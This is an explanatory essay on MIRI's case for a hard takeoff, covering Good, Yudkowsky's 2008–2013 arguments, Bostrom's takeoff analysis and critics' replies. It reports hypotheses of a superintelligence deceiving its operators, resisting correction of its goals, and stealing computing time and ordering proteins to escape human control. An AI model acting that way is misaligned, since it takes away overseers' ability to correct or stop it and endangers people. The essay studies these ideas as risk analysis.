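# Hard takeoff and MIRI's case for solving alignment before the first powerful AI

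## The argument in outline and the people who made it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued from the late 2000s that people must learn how to make a powerful AI safe before they build one. Its main reason was that an AI able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, and nobody could then correct a mistake in it. MIRI's researchers therefore wanted to develop a mathematical theory of safe AI before anyone built a powerful one. Critics have attacked the argument since 2008, some objecting to MIRI's assumptions about how AI progresses and others to its reliance on theory.

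### Intelligence explosion, takeoff and alignment

The central idea is older than MIRI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

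Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) quote the full sentence in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI. Yudkowsky (2013) omits the condition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as many writers do. The condition should be kept because MIRI's argument is largely about how anyone could meet it.

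The loop that Good described depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly raises its own ability to improve itself or builds a better successor. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of collecting it. Let y stand for ability and t for time. If a constant outside effort improves the AI, ability grows linearly, y = mt. If the AI's own ability drives the improvement, the growth rate is proportional to its current ability, dy/dt = my, and ability grows exponentially, y = e^(mt).

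In the second equation, ability doubles every 0.69/m units of time, so the speed of improvement depends on m. If m is 0.03 per year, a doubling takes 23 years, and if it is 36 per year, a doubling takes a week. Recursive self-improvement is compatible with either rate, and much of the later disagreement is in effect about how large m is and whether it holds steady, rises or falls as the AI improves. Yudkowsky offered the equations only as an illustration and doubted that any mathematics could predict the real curve.

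"Takeoff" usually means AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, the rise takes days, weeks or months, too little time for people to respond. Yudkowsky's circle also calls a hard takeoff "FOOM", after the sound of something suddenly expanding. In a gradual (or "soft") takeoff, it takes years, and weaker systems come into wide use before stronger ones exist.

Not all writers divide the subject this way. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) treats "hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms and describes a soft takeoff as one in which machines never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. This merges the question of whether machines enter such cycles with the question of how fast the cycles run. It also makes the gradual side sound slower than it is. Robin Hanson, the economist who became Yudkowsky's main opponent, forecast in 1998 that the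 world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months. Hanson still belongs on the gradual side because in his forecast the economy speeds up as a whole, without any single machine pulling far ahead of it.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend, though definitions differ on whose intentions count. MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Burden and colleagues apply the word to any system that behaves according to the values of some person, institution or group, so by their definition a system could be aligned with a tyrant.

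To explain why a system would not be aligned to begin with, Soares and Fallenstein start from the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would therefore have a reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive its operators if they wanted to stop it or change its goal. It would need only a goal that leaves out something people care about and the ability to pursue that goal well, not malice or a humanlike lust for power.

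### MIRI and its people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders intended to build a self-improving AI themselves. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the official purpose on their tax filings up to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole, and the term covers much of what people now call alignment.

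At some later point, which Burden and colleagues could not date exactly, the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its new aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky still expected, as he always had, that the first self-improving AI would gain almost unlimited power, and the open question was what it would do with that power.

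The institute took its present name in January 2013, although some histories give 2012. Singularity University had just acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid public confusion between the two organisations. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) added that the new name reflected a shift toward technical research. It had also handed its rationality training to another group, leaving research as its only activity.

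Yudkowsky supplied most of the original argument, first in essays and blog posts and later in technical reports. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, oversaw the turn to mathematics. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) recalled being reluctant to give up a research position for the job. Nate Soares, then a MIRI research fellow, succeeded him on 1 June 2015. Soares had written the 2014 agenda with Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who worked on the logic of self-reference, which concerns how a system can reason soundly about systems like itself.

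Two outsiders, Hanson and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, matter nearly as much. Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought the argument to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The field was very small. MIRI's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, held over a week in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google (MIRI blog, 2013). According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and Bostrom's institute did almost all the world's AI safety work in 2014, and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area, and total spending had reached perhaps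 $6.6 million. MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows.

Those figures count only organisations that set out to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. They understate the amount of relevant research because they omit, for example, computer scientists who worked on proving software correct for other reasons. But they show the scale on which MIRI was planning. With a handful of people and no advanced AI to examine, MIRI looked for problems that it could start on early and that nobody else was likely to solve.

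### The five steps

MIRI's writers put the argument in different ways over the years. Reduced to its parts, it runs as follows.

1. AI that improves AI may pass beyond human control quickly. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* sets no date for smarter-than-human AI, which "could be 15 years away, or 150 years". The claim concerns the last stretch: progress is likely to accelerate as AI nears human ability, leaving little time to change the direction of research.
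2. People cannot correct the first such system afterwards. Programmers today can shut down a faulty system and edit its code. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligent one to be able to acquire new hardware, alter its own software and create further agents, and to have a reason to do so if its operators want to change its goals.
3. So the system must be right the first time. If it escapes correction and its goals are wrong, nobody is in a position to make a second attempt. This is the idea of one critical try.
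4. Tests on weaker systems cannot give enough confidence. A more capable system will find strategies that its testers never imagined. It may also behave well during testing because it is still too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.
5. So theory must come before building. Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields application has preceded theory. Where mistakes can put lives at risk, they hold, "it is crucial that the theory come first".

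The word "so" in steps 3 and 5 makes the argument look more like a chain than it is, since a reader can accept or reject each step separately. Step 2 does not depend on step 1, because an AI that took twenty years to become dangerous might still be impossible to correct once it was. Evidence for a gradual takeoff would therefore weaken MIRI's case without refuting it. Besides step 2, step 3 assumes that an uncorrectable system with the wrong goals would do catastrophic harm, not just damage that the rest of the world could contain.

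Step 5 depends most on further assumptions. It assumes that people can work out a useful theory of a machine before they have one to study, and that they will go on to build the machine. Someone who accepts the first four steps might instead conclude that nobody should build it. Yudkowsky moved toward that view, and by 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, according to Timelines Wiki.

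Soares and Fallenstein's own version is milder than the bare steps in two places. They assume that the first design will contain mistakes, and they don't require the whole system to be right the first time. The part that must be right is that the system lets its programmers find and repair the remaining errors, even when it has the power to stop them. MIRI calls this property corrigibility, and research on it is an attempt to make step 2 false by design.

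They also do not ask for a complete theory in advance, since early smarter-than-human systems could do part of the work, provided people can trust the results. Their example of a task that humans must do first is corrigibility, because an agent with a motive to deceive its makers should not be trusted to fix that problem. These concessions make the programme more plausible, since a few researchers might conceivably finish a small core of theory. But the argument then depends on someone identifying that core correctly, years before any system exists on which to check it.

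Opponents have objected at every step:

- Step 1: Hanson expects a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the dispute, recounts.
- Step 2: Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, is far more confident that people will be able to control human-level AI, by Burden and colleagues' account.
- Step 3: Hanson again, if Yudkowsky's summary is fair (Hanson had not confirmed it): no single AI would count for much beside an economy of seven billion people, so one failure need not be final.
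- Step 4: Christiano, one of the four at the 2012 workshop, accepts that there is a first critical try but thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it.
- Step 5: A reader replying to *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the post that presented the 2014 agenda, doubted that useful safety theory could precede advanced AI and argued that the two "must co-evolve".

In a comment only a few lines long, the reader reports from experience that even a primitive prototype was "immensely valuable in thinking about safety". In 2014 MIRI had no prototype of the kind of system it worried about, and its agenda presented it as a strength that the problems it chose could be studied without one.

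### Main texts, 2008 to 2015

- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a volume that Bostrom co-edited.
- Late 2008: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on *Overcoming Bias*, including "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also note a live rematch in June 2011.
- 2012: Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a short survey.
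- 2013: Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on the returns an AI would get from improving itself. MIRI included it in an e-book of the 2008 debate the same year.
- 2013: Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", on whether an AI that relies on proof can trust its successors.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- December 2014: Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, with six supporting papers. MIRI later retitled it "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", as an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains, to distinguish it from a second agenda.
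- 2015: Fallenstein and Soares, "Vingean Reflection", on how an agent can reason about a smarter one whose actions it cannot predict.

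## Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff, 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff in a series of blog posts in November and December 2008, as his side of the debate with Hanson, and reworked the argument in a technical report five years later. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008 collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he predicts a "fast, local increase in capability". He uses "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and "local" to mean that one AI makes the jump while the rest of the world continues at its old pace. That AI could then quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop. Most of his critics disputed the speed, but Hanson disputed the locality.

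Yudkowsky knew that the prediction sounded absurd, and he wrote *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) to address that reaction. It is a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and have never seen an intelligence. One thinks that the new hominids, with their language, might design complex machines within centuries. The other replies that evolution takes millions of years to find good designs and that animal brains have never done anything like it. The second observer is sensible but turns out to be wrong. When a reader called this a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and said he only wanted to stop people from dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The dialogue is not evidence that a hard takeoff is likely, so the case depends on the mechanisms in the other posts.

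### Optimisers that leave themselves alone

Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as two kinds of optimisation, meaning a search that finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection searches blindly, by trying small variations on existing genes. It produced brains, but brains hardly changed how natural selection works. Human brains then produced science and technology, but these hardly changed the brain itself, so an engineer today has the same kind of cortex as the first farmers.

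Yudkowsky argued that all the acceleration in Earth's history came from optimisers that stayed roughly constant while their products accumulated. Natural selection stayed roughly constant and improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Brains that were themselves roughly constant then produced exponential or slightly faster growth in technology. If an AI could redesign its own way of thinking, the optimiser would no longer be constant.

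The 1 December post illustrates this with memory. Suppose programmers ask an AI for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI's own memory runs on X, the AI can install the improvement in itself and use it on its next task. A human engineer who designs a better memory chip can't use it to improve their own memory.

Many readers objected that humanity already improves itself through writing, schools and computers. Yudkowsky replied that these change what a brain knows but not the algorithms it learns with. He illustrated what those algorithms contribute with the example of a chimpanzee, which can't be taught that Paris is the capital of France. The distinction seems sound. It shows that the new feedback loop would differ in kind from the old ones, but not how much faster it would run.

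### Five sources of sudden progress

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and its sequel *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) give five reasons to expect jumps in an AI's ability.

In a cascade, one development makes another easier, which makes a third easier. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing. Yudkowsky guesses that something similar happened to hominid brains, with skill at modelling other individuals leading to self-modelling and then to language. The result looks like a leap, even though natural selection never sped up. He concedes that it is very hard to predict what will cascade.

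A cycle is a more regular version, in which a process's output becomes its input and the same step repeats. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear chain reaction.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, but never general addition. Insights can cascade but do not cycle, since nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful. In *Hard Takeoff*, he expects the decisive jump to come when an AI understands AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it. One reader pointed out that this condition might give people years or decades of warning.

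The fourth source, recursion, is explained below. The fifth is "magic", Yudkowsky's word for discoveries a smarter mind will make that people cannot foresee. Victorians might have predicted flying machines, but not nanotechnology. This is a weak argument for speed, because what people cannot foresee includes obstacles as well as shortcuts.

*Hard Takeoff* also considers a sudden windfall of resources. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. If 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, he writes, that is still "quite a speedup". The planned improvements would then take five years. Cutting that to a few weeks would also require large gains from each improvement along the way, so the windfall helps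 a hard takeoff only if the feedback is already strong.

### Recursion and compound interest

An AI that improves its own research ability increases both its capability and the rate at which that capability produces further improvement. Yudkowsky's comparison with reinvested interest can obscure this, because a saver's capital grows while the interest rate stays the same.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) distinguishes strong recursive loops from weak ones. His example of a weak loop is a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The man calls this recursion, but his income rises only once, to $100,500. Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is whether a windfall would change the system's growth rate much. He applies it to the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design computers. He guesses that if they had computers from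 ten years in the future, the time in which chips double in power might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. The engineers' thinking and the factories limit the rate of progress, and faster desktop computers would not speed up either one.

He then supposes that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Let s be the speed of the chips and y the amount of time that the engineers have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with the time that engineers spend on research, then s = e^y, in suitable units. But the engineers now experience time at the speed of their chips, so dy/dt = s, and therefore

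dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This goes to infinity at the finite time C. In simplified steps, the first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take three years in total. Yudkowsky adds that physics forbids infinite computation and that he does not consider the scenario realistic. Every delay in the underlying research also carries over. If chip progress would have stalled for ten years in the ordinary world, it stalls in this scenario for ten years of the engineers' experienced time.

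The example of the simulated engineers is more careful than the general recipe in the other posts, where Yudkowsky replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). The first f converts elapsed time into a level of ability, while the second converts a level of ability into a rate of improvement. Knowing one function is not enough to work out the other unless something links them, as chip speed does for the engineers. Nobody in 2008 knew the link for an AI that rewrites its own algorithms.

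Yudkowsky also describes loops that failed. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can also optimise itself. In his example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which gives it time to find further savings. The second pass raises the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the gain levels off at 25%.

EURISKO was a more ambitious case. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s to work with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could apply them to its own heuristics, including those for inventing new ones. It won a championship in a space-war game without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky concluded that EURISKO lacked insight. Lenat concluded that it knew too little about the world, and he spent the following years on Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common knowledge. The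 failure of one program is not enough evidence to tell which diagnosis is right.

### The factor k and the first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, to express how strongly improvements lead to more improvements. If each unit of improvement brings k further units, and each of those brings k more, the total from one initial unit is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), provided that k is below 1.

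| k | Total from one unit of improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The compiler is in the first row. Its successive gains of 20%, 4% and 0.8% form a series with k = 0.2, and the total of 1.25 is its final speed.

When k is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit at a constant pace. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before. If k is 0.9 and human researchers keep supplying improvements, each of theirs eventually yields ten in total, so a laboratory could see its progress speed up tenfold while still depending entirely on people to keep the process going.

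The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, or "pile", crossed this threshold on 2 December 1942. They had stacked layers of graphite and uranium under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round is called k. Enrico Fermi, who directed the experiment, had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1 in the finished pile.

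Fermi had his team pull the last rod out a little at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it must when k is below 1. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000 before he shut the pile down.

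Yudkowsky draws two lessons from this. The first is that a tiny change in k can change the outcome completely. At 0.9994, one neutron leads to about 1,700 in all and the reaction dies away, while at 1.0006 the reaction grows until something stops it. The second is that Fermi was safe because he understood the atoms. Someone who reasoned that 57 layers should behave much like 56, or who added bricks to see what would happen, might have killed many students.

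The 2013 report also describes how delayed neutrons slowed the reaction, a detail at least as important for the speed of a takeoff. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile were delayed because they came from the breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the pile's actual k of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

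The growth rate therefore depends on k and on how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, which is past the threshold, the number of new improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. An AI that completes a round in a day would double that number in about a week. One that has to wait six months in each round for a new system to finish training, or for a factory to deliver better chips, would need more than three and a half years.

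Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ from a uranium pile. A pile repeats the same reaction, but an AI can't apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be new. He suggested taking a broad view and asking for the AI's average k. But an average taken over easy improvements may be a poor guide to the harder ones that follow.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

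In the 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky asks how much more mental work an AI becomes able to do each time it puts mental work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked nearly the same thing, which was whether a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

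Yudkowsky sketches three answers. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so work w brings a return of only log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, the first return is 13.8 and reinvesting it adds only about 0.00001. In this world people could build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician, and find that it was not worth the cost.

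In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, which Yudkowsky thinks has been true of the world economy over many decades. AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up. This is roughly Hanson's view.

The third answer is the "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 for improvements that the AI can make quickly. Past inventors could not reinvest the gains from farming or science in bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on existing servers. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design useful proteins, which it orders by email from commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in seventy-two hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which make faster processors.

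The scenario is fast because the AI starts with improvements that need only existing software and machines, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. These quick improvements correspond to the prompt neutrons. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later made the related argument that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware. But if the quick improvements run out before the AI can design those proteins, progress slows to the pace of factories and laboratories.

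Yudkowsky chose the word "microeconomics" because an AI, unlike the uranium in a pile, would look for ways around whatever was limiting it. If it were short of computing power, it would consider buying, earning or stealing more. This makes k harder to predict from the system's current design and harder for other people to keep low.

### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky uses human ancestry to argue against the fizzle. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on hominid brains, without insight. If better brains had become exponentially harder to find, each advance should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a footnote he calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", but holds that a more careful one leads to about the same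 conclusion.

Yudkowsky cites brain size as further evidence. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. The anatomy does not suggest that human thought required a hundred times the hardware. He infers that natural selection, though a blind search, did not meet diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and that an AI at least as good at design should do no worse. He adds that hominid brains took five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

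The hominid record is evidence against the purest form of the fizzle, in which returns are logarithmic from the start. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because it stops at human ability, where a takeoff begins. Yudkowsky reasonably replies that it would be odd for further gains to become difficult at just that point, but fossils cannot settle the question. There is also no unit for comparing the step to *Homo erectus* with the step to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step was a smaller gain in intelligence, the two could have taken equal time even though returns were diminishing. Finally, the record covers a single lineage, and it is subject to a selection effect because only the creatures that lineage produced can study it.

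Yudkowsky also argues from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which he says share 95% of their DNA. Since a few million years of small changes separate an animal that uses sticks from one that builds reactors, general intelligence may have a threshold, where a few final adjustments make a mind far more powerful. He claims only that the gap "lightly suggests" this, because many separate changes could also have added up over that time.

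Later critics explain the gap between chimps and humans in ways that would not apply to AI. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes it to symbolic language and cumulative technology, and argues that going from none to some can happen only once. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that other animals lose almost everything they learn when they die, and argues that much of the human leap came from finding a way to pass knowledge on. Computers can already copy what they store, and people train today's AI on the written record, so an AI would not get the same jump by discovering culture.

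Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in 2008, when he wrote that humans might have little more raw mental power than chimpanzees and just waste less of it. In that case, another sixfold increase in brain tissue would not produce another leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The critics' objections weaken the suggestion of a threshold more than they weaken the argument from brain growth, which does not depend on what set humans apart from chimpanzees.

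### What a k above 1 would imply

If Yudkowsky is right and k passes 1, improvement continues without further human help for as long as k stays above 1, or until the AI reaches a physical limit. That rules out the fizzle but leaves both combustion and explosion possible, since both have k above 1. The growth could happen in one AI or across thousands of firms. Yudkowsky also insists that a hard takeoff need not be bad, since the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

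The argument depends heavily on k staying above 1. Suppose k starts at 1.5 and falls by 10 percent each round because the easy improvements are made first. It drops below 1 in the fifth round, and the process eventually dies out after a total gain of about twenty times the first improvement. Whether that would carry an AI far beyond human ability depends on the size of the first improvement, which k does not measure.

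Several things could push k down in this way. Some tasks have a ceiling, so a program already running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice, according to an argument in the LessWrong thread *Why AI may not foom* (2013). Other improvements need facts about the world, and an AI that has to run experiments must wait for the results. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made this point using particle physics as an example.

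The same reader expected a working AI to consist of a small, well-optimised program and an enormous learned network of connections, which the AI might understand no better than people do. This describes later neural networks well, but it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of an AI editing its own source code. The reader granted that such an AI could still build a better successor. The feedback loop therefore still works, but each round takes longer because someone or something has to train the new network before it can contribute.

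Yudkowsky accepted that an AI's improvement might stall, but he thought moderate improvement was unlikely. When a chain of feedbacks folds back on itself, he wrote, it should either flatline or explode, and only an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns would steer it through the narrow "keyhole" of a soft takeoff. Mathematically, a wider range of diminishing returns produces moderate growth. If an AI improves at a rate equal to the square root of its ability, so that dy/dt = √y, its ability grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Its growth neither stalls nor explodes, and the same is true for any power of y between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky would answer that human evolution shows no sign of such diminishing returns, so his case against a soft takeoff depends on the evidence from fossils and brain sizes.

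Yudkowsky also defended the keyhole argument by appealing to timescales. Processes can take anywhere from geological ages to fractions of a second, and people can respond comfortably in only a small part of that range, so he argued that a process unrelated to people would probably miss it. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that AI starts out on the human timescale, because people do the early research and make the parts.

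By Yudkowsky's own account, human knowledge has built on itself with k above 1 since brains stopped changing, and that growth took thousands of years. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes the same point with a savings account that pays 1% a year and so takes about seventy years to double. For a takeoff in days, an AI must also complete each round of improvement within hours or days, and find enough of these quick improvements to get well past human ability before it has to wait for anything slower. Yudkowsky thought this likely in 2008, and in the 2013 report he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

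Yudkowsky thought people might at least settle whether self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion. He did not expect anyone to calculate when it would start with the precision Fermi had about the layer at which his nuclear pile would go critical. To help settle the question, he proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in, relating mental work invested to ability gained, and say which historical facts would prove that curve wrong.

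## Bostrom's 2014 analysis of takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's question a year after the microeconomics report. Yudkowsky's k is a single number for how many further improvements each improvement brings. Bostrom looked separately at how much effort goes into making an AI smarter and how hard the AI is to improve. From this, he argues in chapter 4 that going from human ability to superintelligence will probably take years at most.

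Bostrom separates the speed of takeoff from the question of when human-level machines will arrive. Someone could expect those machines only in the distant future and still expect progress from human level to superintelligence to take a week.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom defines takeoff as beginning when a machine matches the intellectual ability of an ordinary adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined ability of everyone alive in 2014. He classifies takeoffs by how long they last.

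| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and tools, but not build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing that they had not prepared in advance |

Bostrom's moderate class includes takeoffs of both six months and six years, though by the usual definitions the first is hard and the second is gradual.

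Bostrom also expects early safety research to matter more in a fast takeoff, where the outcome depends on it because people have no time to do any more. In a slow takeoff, he expects better solutions to appear along the way and make most of the early work obsolete.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's analysis rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

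Optimization power, O, is the effort that goes into raising the system's intelligence, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard that intelligence is to raise. The equation is true by definition, since R can only be found by comparing the effort with the progress it produced. Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" until someone decides how to measure the quantities. Using it to make a forecast also requires assumptions about how O and R will change.

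Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few pieces remain.

The optimization power comes from the AI itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world, which contributes things like better chips. At first people supply nearly all of it. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. He says in an endnote that the crossover may be gradual, as the AI overtakes its developers on one research task after another.

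Bostrom expects effort to grow before the crossover because a machine that has just reached human ability will attract money, staff and computers. He expects it to keep growing afterward because every gain in the AI's ability adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

### Overhangs

Bostrom finds high recalcitrance on most other routes to greater intelligence. Better nutrition has already brought most of its benefits in all but the poorest countries. Genetic selection is slow because the children must first grow up. People put enormous effort into making organisations work better, but humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of per cent a year.

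Bostrom thinks machines may be different because of "overhangs", which are existing resources that an AI could suddenly put to use. In a hardware overhang, the world already has enough computers to run many copies of the first human-level program or to run it very fast. If the program runs on a personal computer, a million dollars buys thousands of times as much computing power, but expanding it costs far more if it needs a supercomputer.

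In a content overhang, the resource is human knowledge. Bostrom imagines a descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. It reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. At first its speed makes up for how little it knows, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress, and a lack of knowledge no longer holds it to that level.

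Better algorithms are harder to predict. One missing insight might hold AI back for years, and the program that finally includes it might then jump from below human ability to far above it. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that people see a wide gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, although the two are close together on any scale that includes mice. An AI that has slowly passed the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee might therefore cross the whole human range in about a month.

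Bostrom grants that a change as large and quick as a fast or moderate takeoff would have no precedent, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions took far longer. He still judges a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, because effort will probably rise while recalcitrance stays level or drops. He cannot exclude a slow takeoff, because the first human-level AI may already need the most expensive computers in the world, and chips may have stopped getting cheaper by then.

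### Working the equation

If the AI is past the crossover and only its own effort counts, we can choose units so that this effort equals its intelligence, O = I, and set time zero at I = 1. How its intelligence grows then depends only on R.

If recalcitrance is constant, R = 1, the result is Yudkowsky's reinvested interest again: dI/dt = I, so I = e^t.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (R = I), the two cancel, so dI/dt = 1 and I = 1 + t. The AI works harder over time, but its problems get harder at the same rate, so its intelligence grows linearly.

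If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I². Rearranging gives dI/I² = dt, and integrating from I = 1 at t = 0 gives

1 − 1/I = t, so I = 1/(1 − t).

This reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. As with Yudkowsky's simulated engineers, physical limits would stop a real machine before then.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time to become 1,000 times as intelligent |
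|---|---|---|
| R = 1/I | Infinite at t = 1 | 0.999 |
| R = 1 | Exponential | 6.9 |
| R = √I | Roughly as the square of time | 61 |
| R = I | Linear | 999 |

In every row, the AI applies all its intelligence to improving itself, yet the longest time is a thousand times the shortest. We can therefore infer very little about takeoff speed from the existence of a feedback loop. Predicting a fast takeoff requires evidence about recalcitrance above the human level, and in 2014 nobody had a system at that level to measure.

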